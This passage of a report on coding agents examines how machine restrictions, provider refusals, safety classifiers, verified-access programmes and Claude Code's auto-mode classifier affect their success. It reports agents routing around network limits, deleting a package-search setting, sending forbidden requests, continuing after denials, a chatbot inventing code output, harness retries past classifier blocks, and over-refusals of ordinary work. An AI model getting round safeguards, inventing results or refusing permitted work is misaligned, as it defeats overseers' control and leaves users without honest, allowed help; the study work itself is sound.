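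No agent repeated an operation after an error that clearly meant "read-only" or "not permitted". The wording of an error may therefore affect how much time an agent wastes, although the experiment didn't vary the wording. The logs are full of network blocks, but the loss of administrator rights accounted for most of the drop in success, so an administrator who looked only at the logs would blame the wrong restriction.

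Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, saw similar behaviour when they ran Kimi K3 on SWE-bench Verified in several harnesses without internet access. The agents often kept retrying installations or looking for other routes to the same resource, and they produced substantially more output than with internet access. Another model, used to mark wasted text, marked a smaller share of the output than in runs with internet access, because each retry seemed reasonable by itself. The researchers suggest that the harness should detect such a limit, tell the model about it and end the run when further progress is unlikely.

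Zeng and colleagues also found that OpenCode, OpenClaw and Kimi Code CLI started the shell in the wrong Python environment on these tasks. Packages that the project already had seemed to be missing, and the agents kept trying to fix the problem. On a company laptop, a developer could easily mistake these failed imports for the effect of a security restriction.

Cutting the network can also lower a score by preventing the kind of copying that led Liu and Han to discard their early runs. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of code for games, compared five configurations with and without internet access on tasks from existing projects. The four that found the original project's source code online all scored higher with internet access. Few benchmarks prevent such copying, and none of the vulnerability-repair benchmarks surveyed in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*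 (2026) blocks the internet at the network level. Some of the apparent harm from a network restriction can therefore come from losing access to published solutions, which don't exist for a company's private code. This is less of a concern for Boundary-Bench, because its strict level still permits access to GitHub and agents lost most of their success before the network limits began.

### Swapping the harness

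Davidovich and colleagues also ran two of the models in each other's usual harness. GPT-5.6 Luna normally uses Codex, and Grok 4.5 uses Grok Build. The table shows success on all 89 tasks.

| Model | Codex, open | Codex, strict | Grok Build, open | Grok Build, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | 34.5% | 25.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 76.8% | 62.9% | 82.0% | 74.9% |

With no restrictions, Luna's success fell by more than half, or 37.4 points, in Grok Build. That is twice the largest loss the strict policy caused any pair. Grok 4.5 lost only 5.2 points when it moved to Codex.

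This seems to contradict Liu and Han, who found almost no average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent on code repair. But their harnesses were built or set up to work with many models, whereas Grok Build is a vendor's harness running a competitor's model. *PolyWorkBench* reported a large loss for Claude Opus 4.8 in Codex, which is also a competitor's harness. The tasks also differ, because repairing a function mostly takes reading and editing, while Terminal-Bench tasks need long series of commands, so a mismatch between model and harness has more chances to hurt performance.

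An integration fault, like the minimal adapter that held back one agent in Zheng and colleagues' test, could also explain the drop. In the open trials, Luna spent almost as much per pass through the tasks in Grok Build ($12.85) as in Codex ($13.28), so it was working but not getting results. Davidovich and colleagues don't report why those runs failed. Until somebody reads the logs, the result is good evidence that a particular pairing can fail badly, but only weak evidence about harnesses in general.

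The swap also shows that an agent's resistance to restrictions depends on its harness as well as its model. Grok 4.5 lost 7.1 points at the strict level in its own harness and 13.9 in Codex. Luna lost about a quarter of its successes in both.

### From test containers to company machines

Boundary-Bench covers one benchmark, and it probably overstates how much a typical developer would lose under security restrictions. Its tasks involve a lot of installing and configuring, often on an almost bare machine. On a company laptop, the IT department has usually installed the compilers and set up the project's packages, and many companies run an internal package server. An agent fixing `parse_date` on such a laptop might never run into a restriction. The results apply better to a new project or to an agent working in a fresh container.

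Other features of the experiment could make the loss larger or smaller. Every model used high reasoning effort, so the figures may not hold at lower settings. Refusals by the models' providers also ended some trials, though they lowered no pair's success by more than 2.2 points. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions reduced success but not how many leaks or how much damage the restrictions would prevent, so an employer can't tell from the figures whether a loss of 7 or 18 points is worth accepting.

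All twelve pairs were command-line agents. An editor's agent on the same machine should meet the same obstacles, since the operating system applies the rules to every program. Restrictions like these could explain a gap between a locked-down work laptop and a developer's own computer, where the developer has administrator rights and an open network, but they don't explain a gap between an editor and a terminal on the same laptop.

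The exception is a sandbox built into the editor. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, its agent runs commands by default in a restricted environment that blocks unauthorised file access and network activity. Version 2.5 also let enterprise administrators impose lists of allowed and forbidden sites on every sandboxed session. A download could then fail when Cursor's agent runs it but succeed when the developer types the same command in an ordinary terminal, which would make the agent look incompetent even though it had chosen the right command.

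### Telling the agent its limits in advance

In Boundary-Bench, agents had to discover every limit by running into it, but a company could tell its agents what the limits are. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They studied successful runs on terminal tasks and changed something each run depended on, for example by making a folder read-only or changing the encoding of a log file. They kept only changes that broke the original solution but left another one possible. Seven models then attempted the tasks five times each.

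On the main set of 140 tasks, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% when nobody mentioned the change. The researchers then added a description of it to the instructions, without saying how to deal with it. They measured the benefit as a fraction of the lost success:

(success when told − success when not told) / (success before the change − success when not told)

The average was 71.7%, and the models ranged from 59.2% to 82.1%. For a model with average scores, that would mean a rise from about 53% to about 75%.

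The models usually noticed that something was wrong even without being told. GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of attempts and then revised its approach in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 recognised it in 80.0% but then revised its approach in only 47.1%. Weaker models more often repeated the failed command. A description of the change probably helps because it tells the model what is wrong.

A company would probably see a smaller benefit. Singh and colleagues described the exact change that mattered for each task, while an employer would have to give the agent a general list of rules, most of them irrelevant to the task. Many of the changes also had nothing to do with security.

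The experiment also counts as success some behaviour that an employer might forbid. In one task, the researchers added a setting that stopped `pip`, Python's package installer, from searching for packages. The successful agent found the setting and deleted it. On a company machine, that setting could be a security rule. Boundary-Bench ruled out this kind of success because its agents could not lift the restrictions.

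Standing instructions can have side effects too. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents small programming jobs with and without a 278-word file of rules in the project folder. On hidden tests, three agents scored within 2.5 points of their results without the file, but Codex fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The file told agents to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add idempotency keys (labels that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice). These rules conflicted when the task hadn't asked for such keys. Codex added them anyway, and its code failed tests written for the original request. It passed every test with a neutral file of the same length, so the content of the rules caused the drop. Dhuri ran each combination once and hadn't planned the conflict, so a repeat might not show a drop of the same size.

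Dhuri also tried to test whether a written rule stops an agent from attempting something forbidden, such as using a service without permission. A mistake in the run script left most of that question open, because the runs with the rules file and the runs without any file both had a filter in front of the forbidden services. Agents behind the filter tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, twice with the rules file in place, and the filter stopped every attempt. Of the 45 runs with the neutral file and no filter, 7 sent a forbidden request that reached the service. Telling an agent about a restriction may therefore save much wasted effort, but an employer still has to enforce any restriction that must hold.

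## Refusals: tests and reports of declined coding requests

An assistant can have every tool it needs, on an unrestricted machine, and still not do what a developer asks because of the content of the request. Developers call this a refusal, but they also use the word for failures with other causes. Suppose a developer asks an assistant to check whether a newly published exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) works against the company's own login page. This request could fail in five ways.

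| What happens | What the developer sees | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines | A reply in ordinary prose, perhaps with a safer suggestion | An explanation of the purpose, or another model |
| The provider's classifier ends the request | An error or notice that mentions cybersecurity or a usage policy | A retry, a new session or verified access |
| The provider sends the request to another model | An answer, sometimes with no sign of the switch | A check of which model replied |
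| The product's filter hides the answer | A short notice in place of the reply | A different filter setting, if the company allows one |
| The assistant lacks a tool | A statement that it can't reach the page | A mode or harness that has the tool |

Claude Code's auto mode can also block an action, but this limits what may run on the machine rather than what the model may answer.

### How to tell them apart

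When the model declines a request, it generates the refusal as ordinary text, and the harness treats that text as a finished answer. If the same request is tried again, the model may word the refusal differently or may comply.

A classifier's notice is easier to recognise because its wording is fixed. Davidovich and colleagues recorded five such notices in their Boundary-Bench trials, one from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. The notice may seem to have little to do with the request. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a security researcher describes asking Claude Code in April 2026 about new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at moments such as saving a change. Claude Code returned an error that cited Anthropic's usage policy and linked to an application form.

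Something earlier in the conversation may also have triggered the classifier. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that once a session contained flagged material, even a simple follow-up message could fail, and researchers had to start over. An agent's session can run for hours and include many files, so a developer who looks only at the latest message may not find the cause.

Fallback routing also starts with a classifier, but the developer still gets an answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it had Claude Opus 4.8 answer flagged queries. Whether the developer notices depends on the product. Сизов (2026) reports in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, that Fable 5 displayed a notice in chat that its safety measures had flagged the message. In the Boundary-Bench trials, the agent received an ordinary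 reply from the fallback model.

### How often providers intervened in Boundary-Bench

Boundary-Bench tested agents under security restrictions, and its logs also contain the most detailed count of refusals during agents' work. Each model attempted 801 trials, for a total of 9,612. Providers flagged 98 of these, or about 1%, and ended 73 of the flagged trials.

| Model | Flagged trials | Trials ended |
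|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 2 |
| The other seven models | 0 | 0 |

The 1% average covers large differences between tasks, since all 98 flags fell on 16 of the 89. On those 16, providers flagged about 14% of the trials by the five affected models (98 of 720). Nearly half the flags came from four tasks, which involve a vulnerable secret, getting JavaScript past a filter, an attack on a cipher, and protein design. The vulnerable-secret task triggered both companies' classifiers on every repetition, while only Anthropic's models refused the protein task.

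Security restrictions on the machine did not consistently make flags more common. Davidovich and colleagues had thought they might, because an agent that keeps trying blocked operations could look like an attacker. They counted 28 flagged trials with no restrictions, 41 without administrator rights and 29 under the strictest policy. Claude Opus 5 accounted for most of the increase in trials without administrator rights, and the numbers are small.

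Of the 73 trials that providers ended, 70 failed, including 19 on tasks that could not be solved under the strictest policy. When the machine was unrestricted, providers ending trials caused 18 failures in the affected models' 1,335 trials, or 1.3%. Refusals therefore explain very little of the difference between agents on general command-line work, though they could explain most of it for someone whose job resembles the 16 flagged tasks.

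### Retries and fallback routing

The harness can determine whether a flag ends the work. When OpenAI's classifier cut off GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex reconnected and resent the request. This often worked because the classifier didn't flag every identical attempt. In 25 of the 43 flagged trials, the agent resumed and finished, and 23 of those passed. Codex gave up in the other 18, usually partway through the task.

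Every Anthropic refusal ended its trial. Claude Code did not retry any of the refused requests, so the trials can't show whether a second attempt would have worked.

When a request is flagged, a developer using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex might notice only a pause, because Codex reconnects. In an editor whose harness doesn't reconnect, the same flag would look like a refusal, and the developer would conclude that the editor's version of the model was more cautious. Davidovich and colleagues didn't test an editor, but anyone comparing two assistants can check for this by sending the same request several times in each.

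Anthropic's classifiers flagged requests to Fable 5 far more often than its seven refusals suggest, because Opus 4.8 usually answered the flagged requests instead. Opus 4.8 served 29.9% of all requests meant for Fable 5. It answered at least one request in 27.6% of trials and every request in 12.9%.

These rates are much higher than those in everyday use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic itself reported fallbacks in 20.9% of trials. The benchmark includes more security and system administration than most people's work, which probably explains much of the difference.

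A fallback usually disrupts a developer's work far less than a refusal does. Without security restrictions, Opus 4.8 alone scored only about 4 points lower than Fable 5 with its fallback. That comparison covers all the tasks, not just the rerouted ones, but it suggests that Opus 4.8 was a good substitute.

Fallback routing between Claude models couldn't help with the protein-design task, because all those in the experiment refused it. That included Opus 4.8, which was already serving every request.

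### Why security engineers meet refusals and web developers rarely do

Classifiers respond to what a request is about, and a security engineer's ordinary work looks much like an attacker's. Engineers and attackers both look for flaws, write exploits and test them. At a 14% rate, an engineer who did ten jobs a week like the 16 flagged tasks would be interrupted once or twice a week. A web developer who changes page layouts and fixes forms might go months without an interruption.

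Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides blocked requests into two groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, have little or no defensive purpose, and Anthropic blocks them for everyone. High-risk uses can be legitimate, as when someone tests an exploit on their own server. According to Anthropic, developers don't need special access to review code, patch known issues or sort through security alerts.

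The boundary between allowed and blocked security work is less clear in practice. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. It found an oversight that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. This sounds like the kind of code review that Anthropic expects its safeguards to allow. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) points out that the post describes one person's experience and doesn't name the model. It also notes that Anthropic's usage policy of 12 November explicitly permits security research on systems one owns, and that a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule.

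Security professionals made similar complaints when Fable 5 came out in June. According to Сизов, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team said that the model rejected even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the fallback to Opus 4.8, and suspected that the system reacted to keywords. If so, a web developer who asks for a "secure login form" could get a different model from one who asks for a "login form". Nobody in these reports counted how many similar requests went through, so the reports show what kinds of harmless requests can trigger a filter but not how often.

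The filters have also changed since June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes a new classifier that Anthropic added by 1 July. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The current version, Fable 5.2, still has strong safeguards in both areas, but the Boundary-Bench rates come from Fable 5 and may not apply to the newer version. A company that tested an assistant in the summer would need to repeat the test.

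### Verified-access programmes

Providers relax some filtering for some security professionals who verify their identity. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives enrolled organisations a more permissive service for verified security work. The notice from OpenAI's classifier directs users to this programme. Davidovich and colleagues had not enrolled, so their counts for GPT-5.6 Sol reflect ordinary access.

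Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which began with a single level of access and now has three tiers for newer models. Organisations that use Anthropic's enterprise plan or API can apply for any tier, while individuals and customers on smaller plans can get only Defense Access. Anthropic asks applicants to verify their identity, describe their security work and attest to certain security controls.

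Organisations approved to use the strongest models may get them under a different product name. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, the version with safeguards, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. A security team with Mythos might therefore complete work that a colleague with Fable cannot.

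Approval doesn't remove every block. In an email that Fintable (2026) posted, Anthropic told an applicant that ransomware development would stay blocked whatever the applicant's status. Anthropic also warned that approved users could still have requests blocked by mistake, which they could report through a form. It advised checking the organisation's ID before reporting a block, since a developer signed in under the wrong organisation may not have the approved access.

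Data retention has been another obstacle. Some companies pay for an arrangement in which the provider keeps none of their prompts or replies. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form listed these customers as ineligible. The engineer who wrote the November blog post still objected to this, to the wait of several business days and to the request for a passport or other ID. On 24 November, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the public beta of a possible compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models on Amazon's cloud, must use it to join the verification programme.

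Access can also depend on whether the developer works in an editor or a terminal. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that most prompts to Claude Opus in the editor ended in a cybersecurity block. When the user applied for access and named Cursor as the tool, Anthropic sent them back to Cursor, which didn't yet offer it. Someone using Claude Code could have applied directly. According to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, Cursor has since added a setting that lets an enterprise approved by Anthropic turn off the safeguards for a chosen group of users. A security engineer outside that group would still be blocked and could easily blame the editor.

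### Ordinary requests and an employer's own instructions

Published refusal rates for coding models are weak evidence of how often the models refuse ordinary programming requests, because most tests use malicious ones. A model that refuses 90% of requests for malware might refuse none of a web developer's requests, or many of them. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 public sets of malicious requests, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts. It found that rates from different sets aren't comparable with each other, because the sets define malicious code and identify refusals differently.

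Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSHIELD*, ran one of the few tests on harmless requests. They gave six models descriptions of 731 ordinary repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and counted refusals on safety grounds. They tried five existing defences against misuse, including filters that screen the request and programs that check each action, and none led to any such refusals.

This supports the view that refusals are very rare in everyday programming, with two reservations. The six models were mostly small or openly available, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-oss-120B, and the test didn't include Claude or GPT-5.6 with their providers' cybersecurity classifiers. Each model also replied only once to each description, whereas an agent working on the same task would read files and run commands, any of which might trigger a filter later.

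The study's main purpose was to test security instructions that an employer could add to a coding agent. SkillShield is a method for writing these instructions automatically. Each set is up to 10,000 characters long and goes into the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's request. The set begins with an order to refuse harmful requests completely rather than rewrite them into something safe.

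SkillShield writes the rules in two ways. The "proactive" method starts from known attacks and produces specific warning signs, such as a command that deletes everything in a folder. The "reactive" method starts from cases in which an unprotected agent obeyed a harmful request and draws broader lessons. One lesson might be that a claim of administrator permission is often a trick.

Proactive instructions caused almost no refusals of ordinary work. Refusal rates averaged between 0.11% and 0.14%, and the highest for any model was 0.68%, or 5 of the 731 tasks. Reactive instructions could cause far more refusals. With one set, written for a particular group of attacks, Qwen3-Coder-Next refused 16.3% of the ordinary tasks, or about 119, compared with 0.27%, or 2, under the proactive instructions for the same group. Wu and colleagues think this is because ordinary tasks can share the broad signals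 in the reactive rules, but few contain the exact commands in the proactive ones.

The broader, reactive instructions gave some extra protection. Averaged over the six models, 52.1% of the attacks in question still succeeded with them, compared with 58.4% with the proactive instructions. A company would have to decide whether that gain is worth refusing about one ordinary task in six (16.3%) on a model like Qwen3-Coder-Next. But that refusal rate comes from one set of instructions on one model. Of the 36 configurations that Wu and colleagues compared, 32 had refusal rates of 0.68% or less, and the other four all used reactive instructions.

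An employer's own instructions can create refusals that look as if they come from the model. If a company adds a broad security policy to its editor assistant but not to its terminal agent, the same model may decline a request in the editor and accept it in the terminal. The developer would see an ordinary refusal with no error code. Repeating the request without the added instructions, where the company permits that, would show whether they caused the refusal.

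An organisation's firewall can also block a request before it reaches the model, and a developer might call that a refusal too. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues lost four conversations to blocks while using Claude to analyse old programming conversations for a study of chatbots. The provider's content filter suppressed the replies to two, and a firewall that their university had placed in front of the model rejected the other two.

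### Copilot's content and public-code filters

GitHub Copilot adds its own filters, whichever model the developer has chosen. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat, a content filter, when enabled, scans prompts and replies for harmful material. Replies may still be filtered when a company connects its own model account, because they pass through GitHub's systems.

Copilot also checks whether its suggestions match publicly available code, so that a company doesn't unknowingly copy someone else's work. Depending on the settings, it either blocks a match or shows it with a link to the source and any licence details. GitHub considers matches unlikely. A developer who sees an answer disappear may not know that it was blocked because of copyright rather than dangerous content.

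If a company allows matching code, Copilot Chat shows it with a link in VS Code but blocks it in Visual Studio, JetBrains editors, Eclipse and GitHub's mobile app. Two colleagues could therefore ask the same model the same question and only one would get the code. GitHub's card covers Copilot Chat but not the separate Copilot CLI, so it doesn't show whether the terminal agent would also display the code.

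These filters have confused developers for years. In late 2024, a developer asked Copilot in Visual Studio to explain the difference between `TestInitialize` and `ClassInitialize`, two labels for code that prepares a test. Copilot replied that it had redacted the response "to meet Responsible AI policies". According to Visual Studio Magazine's *Visual Studio Dev Vexed by Copilot's Obtuse 'Responsible AI' Refusal*, the resulting complaint had more votes than any other open issue on Microsoft's Visual Studio feedback site.

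Microsoft merged the complaint with another about blocked matches to public code. The answer to the developer's question would probably include a standard code sample, so a match is one possible explanation, but the developer couldn't tell from the message. The episode doesn't show how often requests were refused in 2024, because nobody knows how many questions went through normally and the merged issue combined different filters. It is even less informative about late 2026, since both the models and the product have changed.

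### Assistants that lack a tool

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) gives another older figure, based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a free chatbot that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot couldn't browse the web, run code or produce images. From 11,429 conversations involving Python, the researchers selected 450 in which the user seemed to expect an ability the chatbot didn't have. The chatbot stated that it couldn't do something in 138 of them, or 30.7%.

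Most of the responses counted in that percentage were honest statements about missing tools, so it isn't a safety refusal rate. The researchers had chosen the conversations because a tool was missing. They found the statements by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so they missed some that used other wording. Current coding agents can run code and often search the web, so many of the same requests would now succeed.

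When asked to show the result of some code, the chatbot in the study sometimes invented the output and presented it as real instead of admitting that it couldn't run the code. It stated a limit in 62.9% of the conversations about images, but only 35.7% of those about running code and 25.3% of those about the web. A chatbot can fake having read a web page more easily than it can fake a picture. If a company has turned off the terminal tool, "I can't run this test" is much better for a developer than an invented report that the test passed.

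The reason a chatbot gives for refusing can also be wrong. In one conversation, the chatbot declined to collect data from a website, saying this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, when in fact it had no internet access. A developer who believed that explanation might look for a more permissive model, which could not have reached the site either.

### The case for the filters and what they cost

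Providers filter security requests because attackers can use the same help as defenders. Code that tests an exploit is the same whether or not the person running it owns the server, and a model usually can't verify ownership from a conversation. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes this as the central dilemma of AI security.

Anthropic argues that the filters make wide release possible, which implies that most developers would otherwise have had no access to Fable 5. It considered the model capable of serious damage without safeguards, and it initially gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations. It acknowledged that, to release Fable 5 quickly, it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, knowing that they would catch some harmless requests.

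Events in June partly supported the argument. A technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards prompted US export controls, and the model suddenly became unavailable. When it returned, the new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, Poireault reports. Web developers who had never triggered a filter also lost access to the model, so a weak filter can also harm people who do no security work.

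The main objection to refusals, made by the engineer whom Claude Code's safeguards stopped, is that criminals use open models with the protections removed. This is plausible, since Wu and colleagues found that the six models they tested, with no added defence, carried out between 46% and 80% of malicious requests. The objection is weaker for attacks that need the most capable models, which have the strictest filters, than for simple attacks that the tested models can already manage.

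The effect of false alarms on legitimate users is hard to measure. Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions includes both harmful and harmless requests, so it gives only an upper limit on the rate of false alarms. It is also an average over all users, and a security team's rate could be many times higher. The effect of each false alarm also varies. With a fallback, the developer may get slightly lower-quality output, while a refusal halfway through a security review can leave flaws unexamined.

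Whether a developer can continue after a refusal depends partly on the employer. The blocked engineer finished the review with GLM 5.3, an open model hosted in the EU, according to KIberblick. A developer whose company allows only one provider's models would have to wait for verified access or finish the review by hand.

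## Studies of permission prompts and automatic approval

A permission prompt stops the agent until someone answers it. In the `parse_date` repair, the agent can't choose its second edit until it has read the test output, and in manual mode it can't run the test until the developer allows it. The developer can't answer all the prompts at the start, because the agent hasn't yet chosen all its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that a user who must approve every edit and command can't start a large task and walk away.

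Suppose a task takes 40 tool calls, the agent spends 15 seconds on each, and a quarter of the calls need approval. The table shows how long the task takes at different response times.

| User's response time | Agent working | Waiting for ten answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 10 minutes | 0 minutes | 10 minutes |
| One minute | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Five minutes | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 60 minutes |

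The agent does the same work in every row. A busy developer might wait an hour for the task in a company's editor, get it in ten minutes from a terminal agent with prompts turned off, and conclude that the terminal agent has a better model. Answering prompts quickly shortens the wait, but the developer has to keep watching the agent.

### How people answer prompts

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At that rate, they reject about one prompt in 33. With the response times in the illustration, the waiting would total between half an hour and nearly three hours per rejection.

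A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests by reflex, partly because users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. But a plan can be wrong in many more ways than a request to run a test, so even users who read every prompt carefully would reject plans more often than permission requests.

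Anthropic reports that 62% of users have avoided some permission prompts by using bypass mode or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. A developer who relies on bypass mode at home will find the same agent slower at work if their employer forbids it.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they decide. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

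| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Are more careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |

Interviewees mentioned fatigue and deadlines. One said that prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described almost giving up on review when a delivery was due in three hours. Some people take extra care at work, which could also make an agent seem slower there, even if the employer has changed no settings.

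Most respondents were more willing to grant permission when the consequences were limited, either because access was read-only (98.1%) or because the agent ran in an isolated environment (82.2%). More than half (56.1%) said they would never give an agent administrator rights. Davidovich and colleagues found that withholding those rights caused most of the drop in success on restricted machines, so many developers would themselves choose the restriction that reduces success the most.

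A denial can also mean different things to the user and the agent. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools let users choose between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach.

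When asked about permissions in general, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention. These answers are self-reports from people recruited through professional contacts and online communities, and people may overestimate how carefully they read.

### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic directly tested whether users pay attention to permission prompts in its own product. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to use a coding agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the researchers recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

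According to Anthropic's totals, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

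The testers probably had less reason to be careful than developers at work, because they weren't using their own code and had nothing to lose. The experiment also compared how often the testers and the classifier stopped dangerous commands, but not how often they stopped harmless ones, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The study is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands in a long series of prompts, but the exact gap between 13.6% and 89% may not apply to an engineering team.

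Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code doesn't send every action to the classifier. Anthropic describes a fixed order of checks, with some exceptions:

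1. If an action matches a rule that allows or denies it, Claude Code follows the rule. A rule that requires approval still produces a prompt, including one set by an administrator.
2. Claude Code allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder.
3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.

In the date repair, the two edits would therefore go ahead without review, and the classifier would check the two test runs unless a rule already allowed them. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let almost anything skip the classifier.

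Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't affect the decision, and hostile text in a file or web page can't affect it directly.

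This also deprives the classifier of useful evidence. If the agent looks up a job's number and then tries to cancel that job, the classifier receives the number but not the lookup that shows who owns the job. Anthropic accepted this loss in return for better protection against hostile text.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as deploying to production, overwriting shared code history and running a script straight from the internet. It allows the agent to install packages that the project already lists. If a company has told Claude Code about its internal package registry, the classifier also blocks installs from a public one. Agents in Boundary-Bench often bypassed network limits by finding another source, so auto mode could stop some workarounds that would otherwise have completed the task.

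Anthropic published error rates for the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Set of actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

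The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history.

If the 0.4% rate applied to each of the ten actions that needed approval in the illustration, auto mode would wrongly block something in about one run in 25 (1 − 0.996¹⁰ ≈ 4%). Manual approval would interrupt every run ten times. Fewer interruptions may help explain why, according to Anthropic, auto mode users produce more.

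The rates are less certain for other companies. The second set had only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be about 10% to 30%. The harmless actions came from Anthropic's own staff, whose projects and permissions may be unusual. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, but now uses Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic says that replacing careful manual review with auto mode is arguably a step backwards, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

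### When auto mode blocks an action

If the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually looks for another way to continue. The developer gets a notification and can approve the action from a list so the agent can retry it.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the usual prompts return. Users and administrators can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. In runs with nobody available to answer a prompt, the agent skips the blocked action and continues.

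A developer who walked away expecting a finished task could come back to an unanswered prompt or an incomplete result. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, reports that it blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode provides a useful check without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

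The developer's messages also affect what the classifier blocks. If the developer says "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code, even where its default rules would allow them. That instruction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen. To lift a block, the developer has to name the specific action, including the branch if the action would overwrite shared history.

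### Which developers start in auto mode

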